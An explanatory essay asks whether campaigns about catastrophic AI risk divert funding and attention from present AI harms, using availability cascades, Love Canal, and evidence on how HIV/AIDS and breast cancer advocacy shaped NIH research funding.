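# Does campaigning on catastrophic AI risk divert funding and attention from present AI harms?

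## What is an availability entrepreneur, and what counts as diverting resources?

An availability entrepreneur tries to advance a cause by setting off a chain reaction of public belief, usually by making one danger vivid and keeping it in view. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) introduced the term in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* to explain why some risks attract laws and large budgets while others that kill far more people attract little of either. The usual examples of successful campaigns are those about HIV/AIDS and breast cancer. The same question about why some risks attract more resources than others has more recently come up for artificial intelligence, where two groups of advocates want money and attention for different dangers.

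One group campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Extinction and other irreversible outcomes are also called existential risks. This group includes AI researchers, nonprofit organizations, philanthropists and some executives of AI companies. The other group works on present AI harms, which AI systems already cause or contribute to, such as hiring software that marks down applicants of one race, scams that use a clone of a relative's voice, and translators' loss of work. Much of this group consists of AI ethics scholars, civil rights organizations, consumer groups and labor unions. Some people belong to both groups.

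Suppose a legislative committee has one free afternoon and spends it on a hearing about extinction risk from AI. Victims of voice-cloning fraud have lost something only if the committee would otherwise have listened to them. It might have discussed farm subsidies instead, or it might have taken up AI only because talk of extinction alarmed its members. Most of the difficulty in the subject is in working out what would have happened otherwise.

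### From a mental shortcut to a public belief

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic, a common mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone with several friends who have AIDS may overestimate how common the disease is, while someone who knows nobody with it may underestimate it. The shortcut often works because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. For example, people greatly overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma, which mostly do not. Vivid cases also increase an issue's salience (how strongly it stands out in people's minds or in public debate) more than statistics do.

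Psychologists mostly studied such shortcuts in laboratories, where they kept subjects from talking to one another. Kuran and Sunstein asked what happens when people do talk. Hardly anyone has tested a water sample or read a toxicology report, so most of the examples that come to mind were supplied by other people. Kuran and Sunstein pointed out that American drivers hit deer about 500,000 times in 1996, and 100 people died, yet few Americans saw deer as a threat, while industrial waste dumps frightened them a great deal. They attributed the difference to what newspapers and television chose to cover.

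An availability cascade, in their account, is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible the more people voice it in public. A salient event usually starts the cascade, but each person's alarm must also add to other people's. If a plane crash frightens a million people independently, they have all used the availability heuristic without forming a cascade.

Part of this is learning from other people. Suppose Ann says that a waste dump is dangerous. Ben has doubts but takes her word for it. Carla would have laughed at the claim from one neighbor, but not from two. When Dev hears it, three sensible people seem to agree, so he sees no reason to check. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. They argue that joining one is not irrational, because other people's beliefs are evidence for someone who has little of their own. But Dev counts three pieces of evidence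 when there may be only one. A cascade can form only when most people know little first-hand and some respond sooner than others. If everyone responded alike, they would all shift at once and there would be no chain. The resulting belief can be very widespread but fragile, because it rests on so little information.

The other part is social pressure. Carla may privately think the dump is harmless but say nothing, because she does not want to seem callous about sick children. An official may exaggerate her concern so that no one can later accuse her of being weak on the environment. When people echo a view to keep the approval of others, Kuran and Sunstein call this a reputational cascade. It strengthens the informational cascade, because Dev cannot see Carla's doubts and takes her nod as one more sincere opinion. As doubters go quiet, other people stop hearing doubts, and some who would once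 have had misgivings no longer think of any.

Journalists and legislators then help turn the belief into law or money. In the pattern Kuran and Sunstein describe, an interest group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies. Reporters cover the hearings, often using leaks, and citizens write letters and call in to talk shows. Eventually Congress or an agency adopts a new rule, which gives the group new occasions to raise the alarm. Because a cascade may or may not start, similar countries can reach opposite results from the same facts. When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, nuclear power was widely accepted in France but aroused considerable fear in the United States.

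### Love Canal

Their main case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it and sold the land to the school board for one dollar. A school and hundreds of houses went up on and around the site. In 1976, after several years of heavy rain and snow, residents began to complain of chemicals pooling in their yards and basements. Over the next two years government tests found 82 compounds, at least 11 of them carcinogens.

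In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife whose son had developed asthma and seizures after the family moved in, read about the dump in the local paper. She went door to door with a petition and organized a homeowners' association. Several hundred families joined within 48 hours, according to the Levin Center's *Love Canal* (2022), a history by an institute that studies congressional oversight. Neighbors who had barely spoken to each other compared air readings and symptoms. The health department gave them test results to calm them but did not explain the figures, and one mother wept over hers, believing they explained why her children were sick.

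On August 2, 1978, the state health commissioner declared an emergency and urged pregnant women and children under two to leave. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else. Governor Hugh Carey, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists who had re-examined the evidence were signaling that officials had overstated the danger. By then, Kuran and Sunstein write, anyone who urged caution risked being accused of helping a cover-up.

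A House subcommittee held 13 public hearings between October 1978 and June 1979 and heard 106 witnesses, including Gibbs. Television networks made documentaries. The homeowners once decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which Gibbs described as a way of staying in the news. In May 1980 someone leaked a government-commissioned study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. A group of residents then held two Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials hostage, and Carter promptly declared a second emergency, which allowed another 700 families to move. That December Congress created the Superfund, a $1.6 billion program to clean up abandoned waste sites, by votes of 78 to 9 in the Senate and 274 to 94 in the House. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up such sites.

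The EPA had begun drafting the Superfund law before Love Canal made the news, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage. A regional head of the agency agreed, in EPA's *Love Canal Revealed a National Problem; Superfund Provided a Solution* (2018), and gave the residents much of the credit. But the hearings suggest that this was not purely a cascade, because the alarm also led to some fact-finding. The Levin Center recounts that the subcommittee sent a questionnaire to 53 chemical producers and learned of several thousand disposal sites, and that congressional auditors who looked at 26 states found that only two had started a cleanup program. A legislator could have voted for the Superfund because of those facts, without believing anything in particular about illness at Love Canal.

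### Was the scare exaggerated?

Kuran and Sunstein listed Love Canal among "costly availability errors." They wrote that nobody had proved the contamination ever posed a significant risk to anyone, and cited follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends. *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, takes the same position. It reports that a scientific panel rejected an early survey of the residents' illnesses as impossible to interpret, and that a long-term state study found no unusual tendency toward early death, cancer or birth defects.

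The published results of that state study support a good part of this. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008) traced 6,181 people and counted 725 deaths between 1979 and 1996. That was 1.04 times the number expected from statewide death rates, which is well within the range of chance. Deaths from injuries, including suicides and road accidents, were 41 percent above expectation. Heart attack deaths were 39 percent above, but that excess disappeared when the comparison was with the surrounding county. In *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009) found 0.95 times the expected number of cancer cases. Bladder and kidney cancers were each more than 40 percent above expectation, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The same paper identifies flaws in the leaked chromosome study, which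 had no control group and tested volunteers, and in which laboratory staff knew whose samples they were reading. A better-designed comparison with another neighborhood found no excess of chromosome damage.

*Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011), however, matched women from the neighborhood to 1,799 births and found a statistically significant excess of premature births among children born at Love Canal before the relocation. That does not prove that the chemicals were responsible, but there is also evidence from cleanups of other contaminated sites in North Carolina. *The Effects of Hazardous Chemical Cleanups on Birth Outcomes*, by Guignet, Vetter and colleagues, found that a cleanup lowered the risk of premature birth by 6 to 8 percentage points for mothers living within 250 meters. These findings cast doubt on a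 judgment that Kuran and Sunstein quote with approval, that hazardous waste sites pose "an almost negligible risk" compared with more fundamental dangers.

The reassuring results have limits too. Nobody measured the residents' exposure before 1978, the cancer study left out every case diagnosed before 1979, and many of the people in it were still young when it ended. Clapp (2009), an environmental health researcher at Boston University, argued for these reasons in the commentary *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that the full account of the health effects was still to come. The health department had cautioned that a failure to find an effect might mean only that its researchers could not detect one, as the Sun Journal (2004) reported. Gibbs accused health officials of a "final whitewash," according to Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency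 Declaration*. Longer follow-up would not solve another problem. The studies tracked people whom the government had helped to move away, so they cannot show what would have happened to the same families if they had stayed.

So the early claims of widespread illness look exaggerated, but the evidence doesn't justify "harmless" either. Kuran and Sunstein say their theory doesn't depend on any one example. That seems right, since the theory describes how beliefs spread, whether or not they are true.

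### Who counts as an availability entrepreneur

Kuran and Sunstein apply the term to people who understand how cascades work and try to trigger ones that will advance their own agendas. Gibbs is their leading example. These people focus attention on specific problems, interpret events in a particular way and make certain information more salient. They may work in government, the media, business or a nonprofit organization, or they may start at home, as Gibbs did. Their agendas can rest on "any combination of selfish and altruistic motives." Many, perhaps most, believe more or less what they claim, since they use the same mental shortcut as everyone else and spend their time among people who agree with them.

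Availability entrepreneurs also compete with one another. Businesses that want a cap on punitive damages publicize absurdly large jury awards, while their opponents publicize terrible wrongs for which juries awarded little. The side with less money can win if it times its campaign well and presses the right groups, and once it has won, it will seem to have been the stronger side all along. A cause that is well funded today may therefore have gained its powerful backers through its campaign rather than started with them.

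Kuran and Sunstein think some campaigns do good because they overcome apathy that no individual could. If people regard a complaint about second-hand smoke as prissy, one more complainer will not change their minds, but an organized campaign might. Even a misleading campaign can be worthwhile. Suicide hotlines have encouraged the belief that suicides surge at Christmas, when donors are most generous, though American statistics do not support it. Kuran and Sunstein decline to call this cynical, and they allow that the donations may save more lives than are lost because of the publicity. The same process can also lead a whole society to ignore a grave danger because nobody hears anyone else worry about it.

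Still, the term sounds slightly accusatory. Their abstract describes these entrepreneurs as activists who "manipulate the content of public discourse," and the three cases they discuss at length are all scares they consider overblown. Their definition is more neutral than their examples. Calling someone an availability entrepreneur describes how they campaign, but leaves open whether the danger is real and whether the campaign hurts any other cause.

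### What counts as diversion

Kuran and Sunstein suggest that concern over Love Canal hurt other causes. They point out that tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise about 300,000. Yet at the height of the concern over waste dumps, diet and exercise received almost no attention as national problems, and the government did little about smoking beyond issuing health warnings. They argue that the government could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less than the Superfund cost.

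They may well be right that there were better uses for the money, but it does not follow that campaigns against smoking or for better diets lost any. The law drew 86 percent of the original fund from taxes on chemical companies, and Congress might not have levied those taxes if Gibbs had never campaigned. To say that resources were diverted is to say that they would otherwise have gone to other problems, and a list of neglected problems does not establish that.

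Diverting attention is different from diverting money. Attention includes news coverage, hearing time, public concern and researchers' working hours. Money includes grants, donations and government budgets. The two often move together, as they did at Love Canal, but not always. A newspaper can give its front page to human extinction in the same week that a foundation renews all its grants for work on biased algorithms, and a single donor can shift millions of dollars without a headline. Attention seems more obviously limited than money, since a front page has only so much room. But a story about AI and extinction may replace one about a football transfer, which takes no attention away from present AI harms.

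Lordan, Tang and Carmignani distinguish two measures of displaced funding in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*. Share displacement occurs when a cause's percentage of total funding falls because another cause grows, even if the first cause receives no less money than before. Dollar displacement occurs when a cause receives less money than it would have if the other cause had not grown. The opposite of displacement is crowding in, where growth in one cause brings more money or attention to another. A campaign might do this by drawing new donors into a field or by making legislators curious about a subject they had ignored.

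An invented example shows how much these can differ. Over some years, funding for cause A grows from $10 million to $60 million, while funding for cause B, in the same field, grows from $40 million to $50 million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cause A | $10 million | $60 million |
| Cause B | $40 million | $50 million |
| Total | $50 million | $110 million |
| B's share of the total | 80% | 45% |

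A supporter of B can complain that B's share has fallen from 80 to 45 percent, and a supporter of A can reply that B has $10 million more than before. Both are telling the truth. B's share fell mostly because A grew sixfold, and B would have needed $240 million to keep its old percentage.

But the extra $10 million does not show that A's growth left B unharmed. That depends on what B would have received if A had stayed at $10 million, which the table does not include. Each of the following histories fits the same figures.

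| B's money had A not grown | B's actual money | Effect of A's growth on B |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $50 million | Crowding in of $10 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | None |
| $70 million | $50 million | Dollar displacement of $20 million |

In the top row, A's campaign brought new donors into the field, and some of them also gave to B. In the bottom row, donors who were about to give B another $30 million gave it only $10 million and sent the rest to A. A's growth can also help a cause whose budget shrinks, as it would if B fell from $40 million to $30 million but would otherwise have fallen to $20 million. The size of the share displacement also depends on what would have happened without A's campaign. If A had stayed at $10 million, B's share would have been 80 percent in the top row, 83 percent in the middle one and 87.5 percent in the bottom one.

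If a foundation has a fixed $50 million to divide between A and B, every extra dollar for A comes out of B's share. In the example, however, total funding more than doubled, so whether A diverted money from B depends on where the extra $60 million came from and what its donors would otherwise have done with it. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they have to infer it from B's earlier trend, from places where A grew less, or from what donors did with their other money.

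Whether the resulting division is wrong is a separate question, which depends on how much harm each cause can prevent and which harms people think most urgent. Kuran and Sunstein accept that death counts alone should not settle such priorities, and they propose safeguards to improve the judgment behind them. In the example, B might lose $20 million to a cause that does more good with it, or it might lose nothing to A and still have far too little.

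## How did advocacy shape research funding for HIV/AIDS and breast cancer?

US funding for breast cancer and AIDS research grew very quickly in the first half of the 1990s, while patient advocates campaigned for more. Federal appropriations for breast cancer research rose from $90 million in 1990 to $465 million in 1995, according to *Diseases Chasing Money and Power* (1997), a history of the two movements. Over the same years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, raised its spending on AIDS from $744 million to $1.34 billion.

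AIDS activists were confrontational. ACT UP, the best-known protest group, accused the drug company Burroughs Wellcome of profiteering on AZT, an early AIDS drug that cost $10,000 a year at launch. Its members protested at the company's headquarters and halted trading on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Over the next few years the company cut the price by about a third. Activists also challenged how scientists ran drug trials and how the government approved new drugs, and they fought over how federal agencies divided research money.

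Breast cancer groups made their disease a political cause soon afterwards. Their best-known statistic was that one in nine American women would develop breast cancer, though some people said one in eight or one in ten. Like the stories availability entrepreneurs tell, it made the danger easy to picture, because a woman could apply it to her own friends. In 1994, doctors diagnosed the disease in about 182,000 American women, and about 46,000 a year were dying of it.

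Funding rose after the campaigns began, but the timing alone does not show that the campaigns caused the increase. AIDS was a new and spreading epidemic. By 1995 it was the eighth leading cause of death in the United States, killing 43,115 people that year, according to *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting*, a report to Congress (Johnson, 1998). Any government would probably have spent more on such a disease eventually, even without protests. Breast cancer is a better test because its death toll hardly changed while appropriations rose fivefold. The New York Times reported in January 1995 that breast cancer deaths had dropped by nearly 5 percent in three years. The campaign is the most obvious explanation for the increase in funding, though promising new science may have helped.

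### Funding compared with disease burden

To judge whether a disease gets an unusual amount of money, researchers usually compare its funding with its disease burden, the total harm it does to a population. The most common unit of burden is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Gross, Anderson and Powe made the comparison in 1999 for 29 conditions, using NIH spending in 1996. The number of people who had a disease, or who newly developed it each year, was unrelated to its funding, and the number of deaths was only weakly related. DALYs tracked funding most closely but accounted for only 39 percent of its variation between diseases. The Institute of Medicine, which Congress had asked to review how NIH set its priorities, recommended in 1998 that the agency give more weight to disease burden.

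Eight years later, NIH spending matched the burden of disease no more closely. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the analysis with spending from 2006 and burden figures from 2004. DALYs accounted for 33 percent of the variation in funding, down from 39 percent. That drop is too small to support a firm conclusion, especially as the two studies used burden figures for different groups of countries. A disease that caused twice as many DALYs as another received, on average, only 37 percent more money.

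Gillum and colleagues used this average relationship to predict each disease's funding from its burden, then compared the prediction with what the disease actually received. AIDS received $2,902 million, nearly a quarter of what NIH spent on the 29 conditions and $2,474 million more than predicted. Breast cancer received $718 million, which was $258 million more than predicted. Diabetes and conditions affecting newborns also exceeded their predictions by more than breast cancer did. Depression fell furthest short, by $719 million, followed by injuries at $691 million and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease often caused by smoking, at $613 million.

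Those shortfalls measure how far a disease's funding fell below a statistical average. Nobody had promised the additional $719 million to depression research, and the figures don't show that the money went to AIDS instead. The underlying spending data are also rough, because NIH could count one project under several diseases and spent more than half its money on basic science, which is hard to assign to any disease.

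AIDS funding, however, is so far outside the pattern that loose accounting is unlikely to explain it. In 1996, AIDS received $1,664 million more than predicted and breast cancer $346 million more, both in 2006 dollars. The gap had since grown for AIDS and shrunk for breast cancer. Gillum and colleagues mention several legitimate reasons for spending heavily on AIDS: it is infectious, medicine has a good record against infectious diseases, and the heaviest burden falls on poorer countries. But AIDS funding was still above its predicted level when they used the worldwide burden instead of the North American one. They thought political influence might be important, which is plausible, but their comparison could not test this.

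Tuberculosis, often named as a disease that lost out to AIDS, received $150 million in these figures, $89 million more than predicted from its burden. Its funding was also above the predicted level in 1996. Part of the reason is that tuberculosis kills few people in North America, about 1,000 a year in the data for 2004, so even a small budget can exceed the prediction. Tuberculosis might still have received more if AIDS had never appeared, but comparing funding with burden doesn't support the claim that NIH neglected it, although the same comparison does support that claim for depression.

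### Newspapers, television and charities

Gillum and colleagues also tested whether diseases that attracted more public interest received more NIH funding. Doubling the number of newspaper articles about a disease was associated with 13 percent more funding, doubling television news reports with 19 percent more, and doubling charity revenue with 7 percent more. Separately, newspaper coverage accounted for 14 percent of the variation in funding, television coverage for 17 percent and charity revenue for 24 percent. Charity revenue accounted for the most variation, despite the smallest increase per doubling, because the gap between the richest and poorest disease charities spans many doublings. After the researchers adjusted for disease burden, only charity revenue still helped to predict funding. Burden and charity revenue together accounted for 41 percent of the variation.

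Including charity revenue in the prediction shrank the unexplained extra money for breast cancer from $258 million to $92 million, but for AIDS only from $2,474 million to $2,306 million. Breast cancer funding was therefore close to what one would expect given the disease's burden and its wealthy charities, while AIDS funding was still far higher than expected on the same basis. Advocacy did not necessarily matter less for AIDS, because revenue is a crude measure of advocacy and some protests, such as shutting down a stock exchange, cost little.

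The association with charity revenue has several possible causes. Charities may lobby Congress. They may also pay for early research and train young scientists, who then send NIH better proposals. Or a disease may frighten both donors and legislators, raising charity revenue and federal funding without either causing the other. News coverage is just as hard to interpret, because reporters write about diseases partly in response to new research. *Whose Deaths Matter*, a study of coverage of seven diseases over 19 years, found that print and broadcast media paid more attention to diseases with a larger community of interested organizations and less to diseases that disproportionately affect Black Americans. Advocacy may therefore have increased coverage, but the size of that community could also reflect who has the disease and how much money they have.

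### Dollars per death

Campaigners in the 1990s seldom argued in DALYs. They preferred simpler comparisons, and research dollars per death caught on. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best traced the rise of this measure in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), a study of 53 diseases between 1989 and 2007. AIDS activists had mobilized against a weak government response, and AIDS eventually received more research money than any other disease. Advocates for other diseases then protested that they were getting fewer dollars per death. Legislators pressed NIH to bring its spending closer to mortality, although NIH officials preferred to set priorities on scientific grounds, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012). Best argues that advocacy changed the criteria for allocating funds as well as which diseases benefited.

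Each group chose figures that favored it. The Parkinson's Action Network calculated that in 1994 NIH had spent more than $1,000 on AIDS research for each person affected, compared with $93 for heart disease and $26 for Parkinson's. The American Heart Association pointed out that NIH's heart program had shrunk by 5.5 percent since 1986, while NIH's overall funding had grown by 36 percent after inflation. Johnson, who collected these claims for Congress, called the supply of rival charts and tables "vast and sometimes confusing."

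Harold Varmus, then NIH director, told Congress in 1997 that such numbers were suspect. He showed that four times as many grants were relevant to Parkinson's disease as studied it directly, because the larger group included basic research on nerve cells. He said there was "no right amount of money" for any disease. He had an institutional interest in saying so, since he wanted NIH rather than Congress to decide how to divide the money. But he was right that the total for one disease depends heavily on which grants are counted.

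The comparison still shows how large the differences were. The table below divides NIH's 2006 spending on each disease by the deaths and DALYs that Gillum and colleagues list for it.

| | NIH funding | Deaths per year | Dollars per death | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902 million | 14,000 | $207,000 | $5,000 |
| Breast cancer | $718 million | 53,000 | $13,500 | $1,050 |
| Lung cancer | $266 million | 181,000 | $1,500 | $190 |
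| Depression | $335 million | 1,000 | $335,000 | $73 |
| Tuberculosis | $150 million | 1,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 |

For each death, NIH spent about 15 times as much on AIDS as on breast cancer, and about nine times as much on breast cancer as on lung cancer. The spending is for the United States but the deaths are for North America, so spending per American death was probably somewhat higher, though this makes little difference to the comparison between the two cancers. *A comparison of cancer burden and research spending reveals discrepancies* (Carter and Nguyen, 2012) gives American deaths and spending by the National Cancer Institute, the part of NIH that specializes in cancer. Its figures work out to about $15,700 per death for breast cancer and $1,800 for lung cancer, also a ratio of nearly nine to one.

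Depression was the most underfunded of the 29 diseases by DALYs, but it received even more per death than AIDS, because it disables far more people than it kills and official tables count suicides separately. Campaigners for depression research would therefore have a stronger case using DALYs than dollars per death. The per-death figures for depression and tuberculosis are very approximate, since the source rounds deaths to the nearest thousand.

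Measuring funding per death also makes a disease look more overfunded when research reduces deaths from it, and this affects AIDS most. Johnson's figures imply that NIH spent about $35,000 on AIDS research in 1997 for each American who had died of the disease two years earlier. The 2006 figure is six times as high. NIH's AIDS budget had not quite doubled in that time, even before adjusting for inflation, but deaths had fallen by about two-thirds, largely because of new drugs. Most of the increase in dollars per death therefore came from the fall in deaths.

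### Why the pattern lasts

The link between NIH funding and disease burden stayed weak after 2006. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compared 27 conditions from 1994 to 2019. Its main analysis excluded AIDS because including it distorted the results. Across the other 26 conditions, DALYs accounted on average for only about 13 percent of the variation in funding, and deaths for about 6 percent. In 2019, none of the paper's five measures of burden accounted for much more than 5 percent. With AIDS included, the relationship almost vanished.

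The difference between their 5 percent and the earlier 33 percent does not show that the link collapsed, because the studies calculated it differently. Carter and Gevorkian used each disease's percentage of total funding, so a few diseases with very large budgets dominate the result. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme values. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) also used logarithms in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, and found that burden still accounted for 29 percent of the variation in funding across 46 diseases in 2019.

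Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) were more positive in *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases*. Across 107 diseases in 2008, they found a strong relationship between funding and the numbers of deaths and hospitalizations. NIH funding does follow how much harm diseases do, but loosely, and the apparent strength of the relationship depends a good deal on which diseases a study includes.

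Past funding was a far better predictor. In Ballreich and colleagues' analysis, a disease's funding in 2008 accounted for 88 percent of the variation in funding in 2019. Adding disease burden and treatment costs raised that only to 89 percent. Diseases whose burden grew did not reliably get more money. A similar analysis of 29 diseases over 23 years found much the same.

One reason is that research money pays for people and laboratories that are still there when the next budget is set. Scientists who have spent 20 years on a disease have good reason to argue for more work on it, and they are well placed to write winning proposals. Varmus told Congress in 1997 that NIH had already committed 90 percent of its budget to infrastructure and multiyear grants, which left new scientific ideas and legislators' favored projects to compete for the other 10 percent. A campaign that wins money once may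 therefore keep benefiting long after the public has lost interest. The same is true of a disease that first won its money on scientific merit, so we can't tell from persistence alone why the funding began.

Nor is the pattern permanent. Between 2008 and 2019, after inflation, NIH funding fell by 19 percent for HIV/AIDS and by 24 percent for breast cancer, while funding for lung cancer rose by 93 percent. Ballreich and colleagues' figures imply that breast cancer went from receiving about 13 times as much per DALY as lung cancer to about five times as much. (The earlier table gives a ratio between five and six for 2006, but it rests on a different set of burden estimates, so the two should not be read as a single series.)

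The largest change was in funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, which rose from $530 million to $2.4 billion. Carter and Gevorkian attribute this to a political decision to increase Alzheimer's research, since the disease's share of the total disease burden had barely changed. They add that some researchers began to mention Alzheimer's in grants that had little to do with it. In 1988, two doctors at Ohio State University had similarly warned that generous AIDS funding might lead colleagues to add AIDS patients to their projects to win grants. If many scientists do this, official totals overstate how much the research itself has changed.

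### How much did lobbying add?

A comparison of diseases in a single year can show that those with richer charities get more federal money, but not which came first. Best went further by following the same diseases for 19 years. For each one, she collected data on spending by NIH and the Department of Defense's medical research programs, the tax records of disease charities, advocates' testimony at congressional hearings and the number of deaths. Advocacy was growing fast at the time, with the number of large nonprofits working on diseases rising from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

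Diseases with strong organizations gained millions of dollars more than those without. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reported that for every $1,000 advocates spent on lobbying, federal research funding for the disease was $25,000 higher the following year. The science writer Virginia Hughes, quoted in The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013), gave the same figure but cautioned that it was impossible to separate cause from effect.

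The one-year delay helps somewhat, because next year's budget cannot have caused this year's lobbying, but an expected budget can. Suppose researchers discover a gene linked to a disease. The disease's charity might double its lobbying because the prospects have improved, and NIH might put more money into the disease because of the gene. The figures would then show lobbying followed by funding even if Congress had ignored the charity. The $25,000 is also an average over many diseases and years, so a charity can't safely assume that its next $1,000 of lobbying would bring the same return. NIH's budget was also growing quickly for much of this period, which made requests for more money easier to grant.

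### Who seems to deserve the money

Lawmakers had once thought of research money as going to the scientists who made the best case for it, for everyone's benefit, but disease campaigns encouraged them to think of it as going to patients. Best argues that this made it matter more whether the patients seemed to deserve help. In an example from The Society Pages, a sociology website, people with muscular dystrophy appear to be innocent victims. People with lung or liver cancer may seem to have caused their own illness by smoking or drinking, even though many of them did neither.

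Best found that lung and liver cancer received smaller annual funding increases than a model predicted from their death tolls and the amount of advocacy on their behalf. Because the model already accounted for advocacy, a lack of campaigners would not explain the shortfall. She attributed it to stigma.

Stigma may not be the whole explanation. Lung cancer often kills quickly, which leaves few survivors to testify at hearings, and Best made the same point about pancreatic cancer. Gillum and colleagues suggest that officials may see less need for new research where a cheap and proven way to prevent the disease already exists, as it does for diseases caused by smoking. Either of these could produce the same shortfall even if no one in Congress disapproved of smokers.

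AIDS also fits the theory poorly. Few diseases carried more stigma in the 1980s, yet none received more research money afterwards. According to Swarthmore College's *Spending Strategy*, Best's later book *Common Enemies* treats AIDS as an exception to the rule that campaigns neglect stigmatized diseases. The exception suggests that patients can overcome stigma if they organize well enough. Lung cancer's gains came mostly after 2007, when Best's data end, so the penalty she measured may have shrunk since.

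### Pressure or information?

Critics of disease lobbying usually assume that it works by pressure and sends money to the groups with the most influence. Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat tested this in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, using data on 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, including cystic fibrosis, sickle cell disease and Huntington's disease.

NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* reports that diseases whose advocates lobbied more were more likely to get a "soft earmark," a passage in the report accompanying a spending bill that urges NIH to support research on a particular disease. NIH then appeared to respond by inviting proposals on that disease. These invitations account for less than a third of NIH's grants. Most of its grants go to projects that scientists thought of themselves, and those grants showed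 no such response. The overall effect of lobbying and earmarks was 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

Groups also lobbied more for diseases with a heavier burden, and their lobbying was more likely to be associated with a change in funding when the science was promising. Hegde and Sampat think that lobbyists may therefore be useful sources of information. For example, a member of Congress is unlikely to know that a laboratory has just found the cause of a rare childhood disease, but the parents' association can tell them. A less generous interpretation is that the groups take credit for money that the discovery would have attracted anyway. The evidence is compatible with both interpretations, but it fits poorly with the idea that NIH simply funds whichever groups lobby hardest.

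Sampat and colleagues similarly found some evidence, in a study of 107 diseases, that funding for clinical trials and other applied work followed disease burden more closely than other funding did. They suggest that such grants act as safety valves, which let Congress and patient groups press for particular diseases while leaving most basic research alone.

These modest effects are fairly easy to reconcile with Best's 25-to-one ratio, because lobbying can be an excellent investment for a charity and still move only a small part of total funding. At that ratio, a group that spent $1 million on lobbying would see another $25 million go to its disease. That is a large sum for a rare disease but less than a tenth of one percent of NIH's 2006 budget.

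The range of 3 to 15 percent should not be applied to AIDS or breast cancer, though, because most rare diseases have no mass movement behind them and few legislators will lose votes over them. Small gains can also build up. If NIH largely repeats last year's budget, a disease that wins a little extra in several good years will keep most of it in the years when nobody is campaigning. That could explain how lobbying with a limited effect in any one year left such large differences between diseases, but confirming it would require a history of the individual grants.

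## Did HIV/AIDS and breast cancer campaigns take money from other causes?

HIV/AIDS and breast cancer campaigns probably took little money from other diseases in the United States, because funding for medical research was growing quickly when the campaigns were most successful. The evidence on foreign aid is more mixed. Aid for HIV/AIDS grew far faster than other health aid. It may have reduced funding for some health programs in the countries that received it, but the best-known estimate of that loss is implausibly large.

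### Would the money have existed anyway?

Rachel Kahn Best's study of 53 diseases showed how much well-organized patients gained, and she later asked whether others had lost out as a result. Her book *Common Enemies* (2019) draws on decades of data about nonprofits, voluntary associations, corporate giving, congressional testimony and government policy. She concludes that disease campaigns did not take money from other social problems or from one another.

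Best argues from history that disease campaigns taught people to donate and volunteer, so without them there would have been less charity altogether rather than more for other causes. Before the campaign against tuberculosis in the early twentieth century, large American fundraising drives had responded to disasters and the Civil War. By the mid-1950s, 77 percent of urban Americans had given money to fight tuberculosis and 70 percent to fight polio. In the 1970s the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the March of Dimes each reported more than two million volunteers. The benefits of a campaign can also spread to other causes. The March of Dimes began by fighting polio and later took on other conditions.

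She makes a similar argument about government. Without campaigns for breast cancer research, she writes, the money would not have gone to hepatitis, and the NIH budget "would just be smaller." In *Budget Battles*, a chapter of the book, Best (2019) reports that disease lobbying rarely became zero-sum, where one side can gain only what another loses, and that campaigns were most successful when the NIH budget was growing.

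That timing fits her view, but campaigns could also have diverted money from other diseases while every budget grew. Suppose Congress has already decided to give NIH another $1 billion because the economy is strong. Breast cancer campaigners persuade it to set aside $100 million of that for their disease, and hepatitis gets a raise of $10 million instead of $15 million. Hepatitis researchers may never know that they would have received $5 million more without the campaign.

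Best can't easily rule this out with her data. She can compare diseases with strong advocates to diseases with weak ones, which shows how advocacy affects the division of the money. But the same Congress and NIH fund research on all of them, so she can't compare the NIH's budget with what it would have been without campaigners.

The HIV/AIDS and breast cancer campaigns probably both increased the total Congress was willing to spend and took some money from other causes. Best found that reformers who tried to launch general public health campaigns never aroused the same excitement as campaigns against single diseases. It would be surprising if that excitement had added nothing to the total, or if the total had grown by exactly as much as the campaigns won.

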